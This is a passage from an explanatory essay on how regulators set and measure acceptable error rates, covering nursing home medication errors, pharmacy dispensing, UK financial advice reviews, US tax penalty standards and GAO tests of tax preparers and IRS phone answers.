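A significant error is one that causes a resident discomfort or jeopardises the resident's health or safety. Inspectors judge significance by the resident's condition, the type of drug and how often the error has happened. They have to be strict about drugs such as warfarin and digoxin, whose helpful dose is close to a toxic one. Under the guidance, a missed dose of metoprolol, a heart drug, is significant, but a missed multivitamin is not. A blood pressure tablet given at 9.30 instead of 8.00 is not significant, but a painkiller given after a painful treatment instead of before it is. A resident may not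 notice one missed laxative, but repeated misses can cause several days of constipation and end in a blocked bowel.

A nursing home can violate the ban on significant errors while staying within the 5% limit, and vice versa. Suppose an inspector watches 25 doses in each of two homes. In the first, the only error is that a nurse gives a resident twice the ordered dose of digoxin. The error rate is 4%, within the limit, but the home has violated the ban. In the second, a nurse forgets two multivitamins. Nobody is hurt, but the error rate is 8% and the home fails.

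Under the guidance, an error rate of 5% or more is a possible sign of wider problems in how a home handles drugs. That is a fair reason to count small errors, even if a home fails over missed vitamins, because a nurse who forgets a vitamin could also forget warfarin. Small errors are also far more common than dangerous ones, so an inspector who can stay only a few days is more likely to see them.

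Inspectors may also learn of errors from records, relatives or a resident's decline. The error rate excludes these errors because it covers only doses that inspectors watched. But a significant error breaches the regulation no matter how inspectors learn of it.

### What a breach costs

A home that breaks either limit receives a citation and has to correct the problem. CMS can also fine the home, stop paying for new residents, appoint temporary managers or end the home's participation in its programmes. It can use these penalties only if the breach could cause more than minimal harm.

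In the Departmental Appeals Board's *Hamilton House Nursing Center* (2002), a judge upheld a fine against a Georgia nursing home with a medication error rate of 7.3%. The decision describes three errors. A nurse gave one resident a stomach drug after lunch instead of half an hour before it. Another resident received an ulcer drug 20 minutes before lunch instead of an hour before. A third took a high dose of ibuprofen with water, though her doctor had ordered it with food. The doctor stated that this had not endangered her. The judge replied that to enforce the 5% limit, CMS did not have to show discomfort or danger, only a difference between the order and what the inspector saw. The fine was the minimum, $50 a day, and totaled $4,350.

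If the inspectors watched 41 doses, three errors make a rate of 7.3%. Two errors would have made 4.9%, and the guidance now in use forbids rounding that up to 5%. The home admitted the mistake with the stomach drug and disputed the other two, so winning on either would probably have been enough to bring the rate below 5%. That may be why it described in such detail when the lunch trays came out of the lift. The number of doses observed matters just as much as the number of errors. In another case, a Departmental Appeals Board judge observed that inspectors had alleged three errors without explaining how they amounted to a rate of 5%.

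A significant error can cost a nursing home far more, even if nobody calculates an error rate. In *Eastern Star Masonic Home* (2022), a Departmental Appeals Board case, an Iowa nursing home failed to give a resident with advanced heart failure a diuretic for at least three days. He went to hospital on the day the staff informed his family. The home had reported the incident itself and corrected the problem before the inspectors arrived. The judge nevertheless upheld a penalty of $18,370, near the top of the permitted range, and the home also lost the right to train nurse aides for two years.

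Most breaches of the 5% limit are more like the Georgia case. ReadyRule's *Federal Tag F759 Medication Errors*, a compliance guide based on CMS records, reports that 3,942 homes, or one in four, have been cited for exceeding the limit, and that 0% of the citations were serious.

### Where the 5% came from

Kenneth Barker, an American pharmacist, contributed most to the method of watching nurses and counting errors. In 1961, he and a colleague, McConnell, found that staff at one hospital gave one dose in six incorrectly. According to *Initiatives for Reducing Medication Errors*, a prize lecture by another pharmacist, *Look* magazine made the study a cover story, and federal grants followed for research on medication errors and on supplying drugs in ready-made single doses.

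In 1982, Barker, Mikeal and Pearson published a trial of the method in 58 long-term care facilities and 10 small hospitals across the United States. Trained nurses and pharmacists watched drug rounds for three hours around the busiest time of one day. The average error rate was 12.2% in the long-term care facilities and 11.0% in the hospitals. Three long-term care facilities and four hospitals made no errors. The researchers tested a limit of 6%, which only 31% of the long-term care facilities would have met.

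Barker and colleagues counted all doses ordered, plus any unauthorised doses given, as opportunities for error. CMS counts all doses given, plus any ordered doses the nurse left out. The two sums cover the same doses, so the CMS formula very likely derives from Barker's.

No published record appears to explain why the government chose 5%. The regulation's official history goes back to 1991, and inspectors using CMS's *Medication Pass Worksheet* (1995) already had to treat an error rate of 5% or more as a deficiency. The limit wasn't copied from ordinary practice, since most homes in Barker's trial could not have met even a looser one. One error in 20 is a convenient figure, and 20 doses was the smallest first sample the worksheet allowed, but that may be a coincidence.

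Twenty years after the trial, ordinary practice was apparently no closer to the limit. In *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities*, Barker, Flynn and colleagues (2002) watched nurses give drugs in hospitals and skilled nursing facilities in Georgia and Colorado. They found errors in 605 of 3,216 doses (19%), and the rate did not differ significantly between the types of facility. Of these errors, 43% were doses given at the wrong time and 30% were missed doses.

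According to Drug Topics' *Despite all the talk, new study finds Rx error rate still high*, the study counted any dose given more than an hour early or late as an error. Nursing home inspectors ignore most such errors. Without the wrong-time errors, about 345 errors would remain, or 10.7% of doses, still twice the federal limit. A panel of physicians judged 7% of the errors potentially harmful, or about 1.3% of all doses. Drug Topics called this "a 7% rate of potentially harmful drug errors", which could be misread as 7% of all doses.

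The true rate elsewhere could be higher or lower. The Center for Health Design (2015) lists limitations of the study, including the small number of states, the convenience sample of doses and the possibility that nurses behaved differently while being observed. The researchers also chose busy units, and 26 of the institutions they first approached refused to take part.

According to CMS, only between 7% and 10% of standard inspections from 2009 to 2011 led to a citation for a medication error rate above 5%. If the typical home had really made errors in a tenth of its doses, most homes would have been cited. Homes may have improved by then. Inspectors also forgive most late doses and may miss errors that a research pharmacist would catch.

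### How much depends on luck

With 25 doses, one error is 4% and passes, while two are 8% and fail. No home can score anything in between. If each dose has the same chance *p* of being wrong, regardless of the others, the home passes with probability

(1 − *p*)²⁵ + 25*p*(1 − *p*)²⁴

The first term is the chance of no errors, and the second is the chance of exactly one. For a home with a true error rate of 2%, these chances are 60% and 31%, so it passes 91% of the time and fails 9%, even though its true rate is well under the limit. A home with a true error rate of 10% passes 27% of the time.

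Until 2013, in many inspections, inspectors who found any error in the first 20 to 25 doses watched another 20 to 25 and calculated the error rate for the whole sample. CMS dropped the extra doses to use inspectors' time better and to make its two types of inspection more consistent. The table shows how often a home would fail under each procedure, assuming 25 doses per sample. The last column is for a hypothetical inspection of 200 doses.

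| True error rate | Fails with 25 doses | Fails with 25 doses, plus 25 more after any error | Fails with 200 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| 5% | 36% | 42% | 55% |
| 10% | 73% | 86% | Over 99% |

The shorter inspection is more likely to fail a careful home and to pass a careless one. A home with a 10% error rate used to pass about 14% of the time and now passes nearly twice as often. A language model assistant with the same error rate would be just as likely to pass a 25-question test with the same limit on errors.

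The citation rates from 2009 to 2011 therefore can't show how many homes were really over the limit. Even if every home had a true error rate of 2%, inspectors using the longer procedure would have cited about 7% of them.

Real inspection results probably vary more than those in the table, because errors come in clusters. Inspectors watch all the drugs a resident is given at one time, and a nurse who doesn't know that crushed drugs should go down a feeding tube separately can make all the errors the home is allowed with a single resident. The result also depends on how many doses inspectors watch. Two errors in 40 doses are exactly 5% and fail, but two in 41 pass, so a home can pass because one resident takes several medicines and receives them all correctly.

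Even with a limit of zero, a home that makes many errors can pass if inspectors watch only a few doses. Federal rules for homes for people with intellectual disabilities require staff to give all drugs without error, but guidance issued in 2015 has inspectors watch only eight doses in homes with 16 beds or fewer. A home that gets one dose in ten wrong has a 43% chance of making no errors in eight doses. It would be more likely to pass this test than the one for nursing homes, which sets the limit at 5%.

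### Errors at the pharmacy counter

Pharmacies have no general limit on error rates like the 5% limit for nursing homes. In a study published in 2003, Flynn, Barker and Carnahan checked 4,481 prescriptions in 50 US pharmacies and found 77 dispensing errors, or 1.7%. They considered five clinically important, about one per 900 prescriptions. At the overall rate, a pharmacy filling 250 prescriptions a day would make about four errors daily, most of them minor.

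Hospital figures vary much more. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) cites a Florida hospital with 2.6 preparation and dispensing errors per 1,000 admissions, and a study of British and German hospitals that found a 26% error rate in preparing intravenous drugs. The two figures use different units, so comparing them doesn't show which staff were more careful.

Regulators mostly require pharmacies to learn from their errors. For example, the California Board of Pharmacy's *Quality Assurance Programs* requires every pharmacy to take part in a programme that documents and assesses errors. A limit on self-reported errors might punish pharmacies for keeping honest records. This approach avoids that problem, but it gives customers no idea how many errors are too many.

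Pharmacists are also supposed to notice when two prescribed drugs are dangerous together, and they seem to do much worse at this. In 2016, the *Chicago Tribune* sent reporters to 255 pharmacies with prescriptions for pairs of drugs that interact badly. In 52% of the tests, the pharmacy sold both drugs without a warning. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.7%, because every test called for a warning, and a pharmacy could fail even if it filled the prescriptions exactly as written.

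### Technicians who must be right 99.8% of the time

A much stricter limit applies to technicians who do the final check of a filled prescription, traditionally a pharmacist's job. Wisconsin allows a technician to check another technician's work only after a trial of at least 500 checks on at least five days, with an accuracy of at least 99.8%, or no more than one error per 500 checks. The technician confirms that the right product is in the container, and the pharmacist remains responsible for judging whether it suits the patient.

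The rule includes no reason for the 99.8% figure, and the figure's origin is unclear. It falls between two accuracy rates that Ambrose and colleagues reported in 2002 after comparing how well technicians and pharmacists checked trays of single doses at hospitals in California. The technicians were right 99.88% of the time and the pharmacists 99.52%.

If those rates carried over to Wisconsin's trial, a typical technician would fail it about 12% of the time and a typical pharmacist about 69%. Pharmacists don't have to take it. The state requires technicians to be more accurate than pharmacists were on a similar task, at least in those hospitals. Some extra caution is reasonable with people who have less training, but a patient gains nothing if a technician fails the trial and a less accurate pharmacist does the checking instead.

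A technician can also score high accuracy without catching any mistakes if there are few to catch. If only one item in 1,000 is wrong, a technician who approved everything without looking would pass about nine times in ten. At the 1.7% error rate in the community pharmacies, the same technician would almost certainly fail. A supervisor who wants to know whether a technician catches mistakes has to plant some and count how many the technician misses.

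### Britain's defence for honest mistakes

Under the Medicines Act 1968, it used to be an offence in Britain for a pharmacist to hand over the wrong medicine, even by honest mistake. In 2009, a court gave a locum pharmacist a suspended prison sentence for supplying a heart drug instead of a steroid, and the Court of Appeal later replaced it with a fine. Prosecutions were rare, but pharmacists argued that the threat discouraged them from reporting errors that others could learn from. NCC MERP opposes treating health care errors as crimes for much the same reason.

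Since April 2018, pharmacists and registered technicians in community pharmacies have had a defence against prosecution for inadvertent dispensing errors, and the government extended it to hospitals in 2022. The defence depends on the pharmacist's conduct and sets no limit on the number of errors. The pharmacist must have been acting as a professional and must not have known about the error when supplying the medicine. A pharmacist who later discovers the error must normally make sure that someone tells the patient promptly, and can lose the defence by failing to do so. Professional regulators can still take action, and patients can still sue.

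## How financial advice is judged by reviewing client files

An inspector can check a tablet against the doctor's order, but financial advice has no equivalent to check it against, and the client's gain or loss is a poor measure of its quality. If an adviser tells a couple to put their house deposit into shares when they need the money in two years, the advice is bad even if the market rises. A well-off client who can leave her savings invested for 20 years may follow good advice and still lose a fifth of them in the first year.

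Looking at more clients' results doesn't help much. If an adviser gives 100 couples the same advice in the same month, the market will make nearly all of them richer or nearly all of them poorer, so 100 results are little more informative than one. The results of pension advice can also take 30 years to appear.

Regulators judge how the adviser arrived at the recommendation. They require advice to be suitable, that is, to fit the client's needs, means and tolerance for loss. A reviewer checks whether the recommendation fits what the adviser learned about the client, using the meeting notes, risk questionnaires, product research and explanatory report in the client file. In *Instructions for Investment Advice Assessment Tool (IAAT)*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tells its assessors to consider what a reasonably competent firm should have known when it gave the advice, without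 hindsight. This standard resembles the one English courts apply to doctors.

### From a file to a verdict

The FCA designed the sample for *The Assessing Suitability Review* (2017) to represent all pension and investment advice given in 2015. With help from an outside statistician, it grouped firms by size, then randomly selected firms from each group and files from each firm. The sample contained 1,142 files from 656 firms, and 481 of those firms supplied only one file each. This is enough to estimate the error rate of the whole sector, but it shows very little about any one firm, because a firm that gets three files in ten wrong would still pass a one-file review 70% of the time.

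An assessor then works through a template. The FCA's current template for investment advice is a spreadsheet, in which the assessor first checks whether the firm collected the information it needed. If too much is missing, the assessor normally stops, because the firm needed the same information to make the recommendation that the assessor needs to judge it. If the gaps are less serious, the assessor can still compare the recommendation with the client's circumstances. The assessor has to record enough evidence for a second person to reach a view without opening the file.

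The template suggests a verdict, but the assessor decides. In the FCA's separate template for pension transfers, a single listed example of unsuitability triggers the suggested verdict "unsuitable", and the assessor must explain in writing why the suggestion is right or wrong.

Firms can also dispute the facts. In the 2017 review, 119 firms commented on the FCA's findings about their files, and the FCA changed its findings for 35 of them, or about one in 19 of all the firms reviewed. Some of those changes may have concerned paperwork and not suitability. Even so, a reviewer judges advice by reading another professional's notes, and sometimes makes mistakes.

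### What to do with an unclear file

The 2017 review rated 93.1% of advice suitable, 4.3% unsuitable and 2.5% unclear, meaning that the file held too little information to judge. The 95% confidence interval for suitable advice ran from 91.2% to 94.7%. The FCA treats an unclear file as a breach of its rules, because the firm has not taken reasonable steps to make sure its advice is suitable. The error rate is 4.3% if only unsuitable advice counts as an error, and 6.9% if unclear files count too. For advice on building up a pension, counting unclear files nearly doubles the rate, from 5.5% to 10.4%.

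The verdict matters far more in the FCA's reviews of defined benefit transfers. A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life. Someone who transfers out gives up that guarantee for a sum to invest, which may run out. The FCA believes transferring is unsuitable for most people. The table compares the 2017 review with the results in *Defined Benefit (DB) transfers* (2020). The 2020 results include files on former members of the British Steel Pension Scheme, many of whom transferred out when the scheme asked them to choose a new arrangement.

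| Review | Files | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, leaving out unclear files | Unsuitable or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pension and investment advice, 2017 | 1,142 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Pension transfers, phases 1 and 2 | 88 | 17% | 27% | 53% |
| Pension transfers, phase 3 | 154 | 29% | 38% | 52% |
| Pension transfers, phase 4 | 377 | 17% | 23% | 45% |
| British Steel transfers | 192 | 47% | 69% | 79% |

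Between the first and last general reviews of transfers, the share of files that failed dropped from 53% to 45%, entirely because fewer files were unclear. The share rated unsuitable stayed at 17%. Firms had often failed to record what the client expected to earn and spend in retirement, and without that information nobody can judge whether giving up a guaranteed income is sensible.

Leaving out the unclear files may bias the rate of unsuitable advice upward. According to the FCA's *Transcript for DBAAT video*, an assessor who finds important information missing from a transfer file should stop, unless the advice already looks unsuitable. An incomplete file can therefore be rated unsuitable but not suitable. Suppose 70 of 100 files are complete and 14 of those are unsuitable, a rate of 20%. If assessors also rate ten of the 30 incomplete files unsuitable and leave out the other 20, the rate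 rises to 24 in 80, or 30%. The FCA used the template in its 2019 review, according to *Defined Benefit Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT)*, and has since updated it.

The FCA is stricter about defined benefit (DB) pension transfers because it requires advisers to start by assuming that a transfer is unsuitable. A file that doesn't explain why the client is an exception therefore counts against the adviser. The FCA had planned to drop this assumption but kept it after finding more unsuitable advice, as Professional Pensions reported in *Unsuitable advice prompts FCA U-turn on DB transfer assumption*.

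None of the transfer figures is an error rate for all transfer advice. The FCA concentrated on the busiest firms, then asked for files from those that seemed more likely to give unsuitable advice. It also looked mainly at recommendations to transfer, so its sample includes very few clients whom advisers told not to transfer, probably correctly in most cases. *Our work on Defined Benefit Pension Transfers* nevertheless compares the FCA's first result, 47% suitable, with the roughly 90% for other pension advice. Selection must explain some of that gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

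The FCA also saw some improvement over time, because 60% of the files from 2018 were suitable, up from 47% for 2017. The figure for 2015 was higher, at 73%, but it came from only 22 files.

### What the regulator did at each level of failure

The FCA does not publish a maximum share of unsuitable advice, so its actions show what it tolerates better than its statements do. When it described transfer advice as "well below our objective for this market", it did not give the objective as a number.

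The FCA called the results positive, with 6.9% of files failing. The failure rate was 9.2% for independent advisers and 3.0% for restricted advisers, who recommend from a limited range. It was 10.7% for firms with three to 24 advisers and 3.8% for the largest firms. The FCA was "not concerned by the differences" and saw little to gain from supervising the groups with higher failure rates more closely. It preferred to work on common causes of bad advice, such as recommending more risk than a client could bear.

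After about half of the transfer files failed, the FCA called the standard "unacceptable" in *Key findings on our recent work on pension transfer advice* and requested data from every firm allowed to give such advice. After an earlier review of 18 firms, two had stopped advising on transfers and two more had given up their permissions, according to Money Age's *FCA 'disappointed' with findings from pension transfer advice review*. By June 2020, the FCA had 30 enforcement investigations under way and 745 firms had changed their permissions, but 311 of those firms had not advised on a transfer for years, so the total overstates how many bad advisers left. The FCA also expected firms to review their past advice and compensate clients where necessary. Four in five British Steel files failed, and the FCA decided to write to about 7,700 former members to help them check their advice and complain.

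Judging by these figures, the FCA would tolerate failures in about one file in ten but not in nearly half. The reviews do not show at what rate between the two it would have intervened.

Like nursing home inspectors, the FCA seems to have weighed how much harm an error could do as well as how often errors occurred. In the 2017 review, 47% of files either broke the disclosure rules or could not be shown to meet them, mostly because firms described their charges too vaguely. That is about the same failure rate as for transfers, but the FCA responded to the disclosure failures by saying it was disappointed and planning a programme of publications, speeches and events. A client who sees a wide range of possible fees has lost much less than one who has given up a guaranteed income, and only six of the 1,142 files contained no information about costs.

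### Sending in a client

A file contains only what the adviser wrote down. An adviser who pushed a nervous client into buying shares can produce a tidy questionnaire showing that the client had an appetite for risk, and one who gave excellent advice may have kept poor notes. In mystery shopping, the regulator sends someone to pose as a client and report what the adviser said. The reviewers know the shopper's circumstances, so they can also see what the adviser failed to ask.

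The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has used a variant called shadow shopping alongside its file reviews. It recruits people who really want advice, and they share the advice they receive with ASIC. In ASIC's 2012 report on retirement advice, most participants thought well of their advice, including many whose advice the reviewers rated poor. Client satisfaction is therefore little better than investment returns as a measure of error. Shadow shopping is slow and expensive, so the samples are small and the estimates imprecise.

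### American rules and automated advice

US brokers long worked under a suitability rule that required a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suited at least some investors, that it suited the particular customer, and that a series of trades was not excessive. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers making recommendations to retail customers to act in the customer's best interest, consider costs and reasonably available alternatives, and not put the firm's interests first. A recommendation that suits the customer can now breach the rules if the broker chose it over an equally good, cheaper product to earn the commission. This widens the definition of an error, so the same files could produce a higher error rate under the new rule. Like the FCA, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) judges a recommendation at the time the broker made it. Neither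 the suitability rule nor Regulation Best Interest includes a permitted share of bad recommendations.

Regulators generally hold automated services, often called robo-advisers, to the same duties as human advisers and add requirements for the software. In 2017, SEC staff advised firms to consider whether their online questionnaires collect enough information and deal with contradictory answers, and to test the algorithm before release and monitor it afterwards. Under ASIC's more detailed 2016 guidance, a firm should have a documented plan for testing its algorithms, someone who understands how they work, and a way to suspend the service when it finds an error.

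These requirements make sense because software repeats its mistakes. A faulty rule that affects 1% of a service's 200,000 clients gives 2,000 people bad advice, yet a reviewer who draws 50 files at random has only a 39% chance of picking even one of theirs. A tester who invents clients with unusual combinations of age, debt and savings could find the fault before anyone relies on the service, if the software always gives the same advice for the same answers. Language model assistants often don't, so one correct response from them is weaker evidence that the next will be correct.

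### Suggestions designed for a group

Targeted support, a UK regime that began on 6 April 2026, moves further away from individual assessment. It lets an authorised firm suggest an investment or a pension decision that the firm has designed for a group of similar customers. The FCA set out the rules in *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025), and its board finalised them in February 2026 with only minor changes, according to *PS25/22*.

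The FCA's case for targeted support depends on comparing it with what people would do otherwise. Only 9% of UK adults received regulated advice on investments or pensions in the year to May 2024, and many people turn to relatives or social media instead. The FCA estimates that firms could offer targeted support to at least 18 million people within a decade. Under its guidance, firms should provide the service only where they reasonably expect it to leave people better off than they would be with no support. The FCA did not intend this as a standard for judging individual suggestions.

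A firm first defines a segment of customers by a shared need and, where relevant, by characteristics they must have or lack. It then chooses one suggestion for the segment, though that suggestion may include several options. The firm must confirm that a customer fits the segment before making the suggestion. The segment must be defined in enough detail for the firm to judge suitability, but not so much that it amounts to a comprehensive look at a person's circumstances. Because the rules limit how much the firm can take into account when designing its suggestions, some are bound to be wrong for the people who receive them.

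The FCA acknowledges this in its text but gives no acceptable number. The firm must have reasonable grounds for believing that the suggestion suits "an individual in that consumer segment", whom the rules define as "a notional natural person". The guidance adds that a real client may have relevant circumstances that the segment doesn't cover. In that case, the firm must not make the suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, of information indicating that the suggestion may be unsuitable.

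Suppose a firm suggests a diversified fund to 1,000 customers who have large cash savings, no expensive debts and no plans to spend the money within five years. Twenty of them, or 2%, are about to give up work to care for a parent and will soon need their savings, so the suggestion is wrong for them. If the firm grouped these customers reasonably and had no way of knowing, it has probably not broken the suitability rules. If one of the 20 had mentioned the parent during the conversation, the firm would have had to consider whether the suggestion still fitted and, if it didn't, change it or end the process.

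How much a firm ought to know about a customer depends partly on how it stores its records. The duty covers relevant information that the firm holds and that its targeted support staff can readily access, or should be able to. Something a customer disclosed in a mortgage application several years earlier would not necessarily count. During the consultation, 14 respondents warned that the duty could push firms towards digital-only services, where customers have fewer chances to volunteer inconvenient facts. The FCA kept it because ignoring such facts would conflict with firms' other obligations. A firm that used a language model assistant for targeted support would have the opposite problem, because people disclose all sorts of things in a chat.

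Firms must review the service regularly and consider whether each suggestion still suits its customer segment, but the FCA does not require them to track what happens to each customer. A customer who loses money can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but in their *Joint Statement on Targeted Support* the FCA and the ombudsman describe suitability as a "point in time assessment", not one made with hindsight. The ombudsman still decides what is fair and reasonable in each case.

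The FCA also banned the suggestions for which individual differences matter most, because it was unwilling to accept the errors that come with advising people as a group on these decisions. Firms cannot use targeted support to recommend a particular annuity, a purchase that is usually irreversible, or combining several pensions. They also cannot use it for pensions with guaranteed benefits, the kind involved in the transfer reviews.

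In *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation*, Panayi reported that only 13 firms had applied at first and seven had been approved. The FCA had initially estimated that about 96 firms would offer targeted support. It plans to review the regime within two years of opening applications, and may ask firms how many customers received and followed suggestions, how much they invested and how many complained. The list does not include the share of suggestions that were unsuitable for the customers who received them, which the FCA could estimate only by checking a sample of customers individually.

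## Confidence levels for tax advice and acceptance tests for tax software

US tax rules state how likely a piece of advice must be to be right, at least where the law is unsettled, whereas financial regulators don't state how likely a recommendation must be to suit the client. A taxpayer who isn't sure whether an expense is deductible still has to take a position on the return, and the rules set how likely that position must be to survive a challenge. If the likelihood is too low and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) successfully challenges the position, the taxpayer owes a penalty as well as the tax.

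### How sure a taxpayer has to be

The rules use four standards, and only the highest has an official percentage today. The eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, the federal regulation on penalties, defines that standard, "more likely than not", as a chance of more than 50% that the position would stand. The next standard is substantial authority, which a position has when the statutes, regulations, court decisions and official rulings in its favour carry substantial weight compared with those against it. The regulation ranks this below "more likely than not" but gives no percentage. Practitioners usually put it at about 40%.

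A former Treasury rule for paid preparers set a "realistic possibility" at about one chance in three. The phrase still appears in the rule for taxpayers who depart from a published IRS ruling. The lowest standard is a "reasonable basis", which practitioners often put at about 20%. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes it only in words, as "significantly higher than not frivolous" and more than merely arguable.

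The table shows what happens when a taxpayer takes a position, loses, and turns out to have substantially understated the tax. Disclosing a position means pointing it out to the IRS on the return.

| Standard the position meets | Rough chance of standing | Source of the figure | Result if the taxpayer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Current regulation | No penalty |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Practitioners | No penalty |
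| Realistic possibility | About 33% | Former rule for preparers | Penalty unless disclosed |
| Reasonable basis | About 20% | Practitioners | Penalty unless disclosed |
| None of these | Lower | | Penalty even if disclosed |

The rules are stricter for tax shelters, where disclosure doesn't help and an individual must also reasonably believe that the position is more likely than not correct.

Congress has changed these limits several times. Until 1993, a disclosed position only had to be "not frivolous", according to the Federal Register, and Congress then raised the requirement to a reasonable basis. It later made the standard for preparers too strict. The law firm Foster Garvey's *New Bailout Law Bails Out More Than Just Financial Institutions* explains that a preparer could owe a penalty for an undisclosed position unless it was more likely than not correct, while the client needed only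 substantial authority. The IRS could therefore penalise a preparer for advice that the client could safely follow. In 2008, Congress lowered the preparer's standard to match the client's.

### A doubtful deduction

Suppose a self-employed designer deducts $40,000 for a kind of expense on which courts have disagreed, which cuts her tax from $45,000 to $35,000. If the IRS disallows the deduction and she loses in court, she has understated her tax by $10,000. This counts as a substantial understatement because it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. She would owe a penalty of 20% of the understatement, or $2,000, on top of the $10,000 and interest.

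If her accountant gives the position a 45% chance of being upheld, she can claim the deduction without disclosing the position, and she will owe no penalty if she loses. At 25%, she avoids the penalty only if she discloses the position. At 10%, disclosure doesn't protect her. If the deduction had saved her only $4,000, this penalty would not apply, and a reasonable basis would normally protect her from a separate penalty for negligence.

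When estimating whether a tax position would succeed, an accountant has to ignore the chance that the IRS never examines the return. Otherwise almost any position would meet the required confidence level. If the IRS examined one return in 100, a position with a 10% chance in court would stand 99.1% of the time.

The designer herself might not ignore the chance of an examination. Suppose the IRS examines 5% of returns like hers but every return that discloses a doubtful position. If the deduction has a 25% chance in court, claiming it without disclosure costs her an average of 5% × 75% × $12,000, or $450. Disclosing it costs 75% × $10,000, or $7,500. In practice, disclosure doesn't make an examination certain, but the gap is so wide that the penalty gives her little reason to disclose. The system therefore depends heavily on accountants who refuse to prepare returns that leave such positions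 undisclosed.

### Why the law forgives a wrong opinion more easily than a wrong sum

By the practitioners' figures, an adviser could be wrong about six doubtful positions in ten, or eight in ten with disclosure, without the client owing a penalty. A nursing home fails its inspection if one dose in 20 is wrong, but inspectors count every dose they see, whereas the tax standards matter only for the few entries on which the law is unclear. If one entry on a 50-entry return has a 40% chance of being right and the rest are correct, the expected error rate for the whole return is 1.2%.

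These percentages are also opinions. Nobody appears to check whether the positions that advisers give a 40% chance of winning do win about 40% of the time, and checking would be hard because the IRS never challenges most of them.

The tolerance is reasonable because an unsettled question has no right answer when the taxpayer files. Under the regulation, two opposite positions on the same item can both have substantial authority. A taxpayer whose position had substantial authority when the return was filed, or at the end of the tax year, keeps the protection even if a court later rejects that position.

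No statute or ruling supports an arithmetic error such as adding 7 and 5 to make 13, and anyone who checked would find the mistake. The taxpayer can avoid a penalty only through a separate exception for people who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. This exception can cover an isolated slip in calculating or copying a figure, and it depends mainly on how hard the taxpayer tried to get the tax right.

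Unlike an English doctor under the Bolam test, a tax adviser can't rely on the support of respected colleagues. The regulation excludes textbooks, journal articles and professionals' opinions from its list of authorities, so other accountants' agreement with a position adds no support beyond the statutes and cases they cite.

### Seventeen wrong returns out of 19

Most errors that investigators have found in tax returns involve settled law. In early 2014, staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as customers at 19 offices of tax preparation chains. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (McTigue, 2014) reported that only two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. GAO had worked out the correct returns beforehand with help from Congress's tax specialists.

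Ten of the preparers met a waitress who had unreported cash tips and two children, one of whom lived elsewhere. The other nine met a mechanic who had income from side jobs. Twelve of the 19 left out income that didn't appear on an employer's form, and three of the ten claimed a credit for the waitress's child who lived elsewhere. Her refund should have been $3,804. Leaving out the tips made it $654 too high, and claiming the second child as well made it $3,718 too high. Two preparers showed the mechanic his refund with and without the side income and then left the income out, which looks more like misconduct than a mistake.

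The error rate is 89% if every wrong refund counts, but four of the 17 wrong refunds were within $52 of the right amount. The rate falls to 68% if only errors of $100 or more count, and to 37% if only errors above $2,600 count. All but one of the wrong refunds were too large, so few real customers would have complained.

GAO warned against applying its results to the whole industry. It visited only chains, not accountancy or law firms, in one metropolitan area of a state that did not regulate preparers. But a similar GAO investigation in 2006 had found mistakes in all 19 visits.

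IRS audits of a much broader sample of returns, covering 2006 to 2009, led to estimated error rates of 60% for paid preparers' returns and 50% for self-prepared returns. This doesn't show that people would make fewer errors on their own, because those with complicated returns are more likely to pay for help, and a preparer can't report income that a client conceals.

In 2014, people in most states could prepare tax returns for money without passing an exam. The IRS had tried to require testing and continuing education, but federal courts ruled that it lacked the authority. Oregon had tested its preparers since the 1970s, and GAO estimated that the odds of a return being accurate were 72% higher there than for comparable returns elsewhere. If 40% of returns elsewhere were accurate, about 53% would be accurate in Oregon. California required education but no licensing exam, and its returns were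 less likely than average to be accurate. The exam may explain why Oregon did better, but two states are too few to tell.

### The tax agency's own answers

Taxpayers can also phone the IRS. GAO staff made 1,574 anonymous calls for *Tax Administration* (1987) and got correct answers 79% of the time. The following year, GAO made 1,908 calls, and the share of correct answers fell to 64%. IRS staff struggled most when they had to ask the caller for more information or when the law had recently changed. Most of the Tax Reform Act of 1986 first applied to the returns taxpayers were preparing in 1988, so harder questions may explain part of the drop.

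The IRS also ran its own test calls, and GAO objected to how it scored them. According to GAO's *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989), the IRS reported an error rate of 30.8% in March 1989, based on only 29 of its 62 test questions. The IRS had added a new category of response to its accuracy figures, and many of the answers it wanted to count as correct were incomplete and potentially misleading.

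The IRS calculated that 62.8% of answers in 14,876 test calls were correct for the full 1989 season. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990) reports that GAO scored 577 of those calls itself and found 67.2% correct. GAO accepted the IRS's overall figure but rejected a scoring revision that would have raised it. An agency that counts incomplete answers as correct can report better accuracy without giving better advice, which has much the same effect as lowering its target.

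The accuracy of the IRS's answers to test questions rose to 77% in 1990 and 84% in 1991, according to GAO's *A Generally Successful Filing Season in 1991*. The agency's goal for 1991 was 85%, which allowed for wrong answers to up to about one in seven questions. The IRS set this goal itself and had good reason to choose one it could reach.

More recently, the Treasury's inspector for tax administration, TIGTA (2026), assessed both the quality and the accuracy of telephone help from the IRS, which answered more than 28 million calls in the 2025 fiscal year. TIGTA staff listened to 200 recorded calls to two telephone lines and found that about a quarter of callers got poor service (Journal of Accountancy, *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*). An unclear answer could count as poor service, so this figure is not comparable with the error rates from the 1980s. The Taxpayer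 Advocacy Panel (2025), a group of volunteers who advise the IRS, recommended a new index of telephone service that would include the accuracy of the answers.

A caller who follows a wrong answer from the IRS still owes the correct tax. Federal law requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its erroneous advice, but only if the advice was in writing.

### A test that software can retake until it passes

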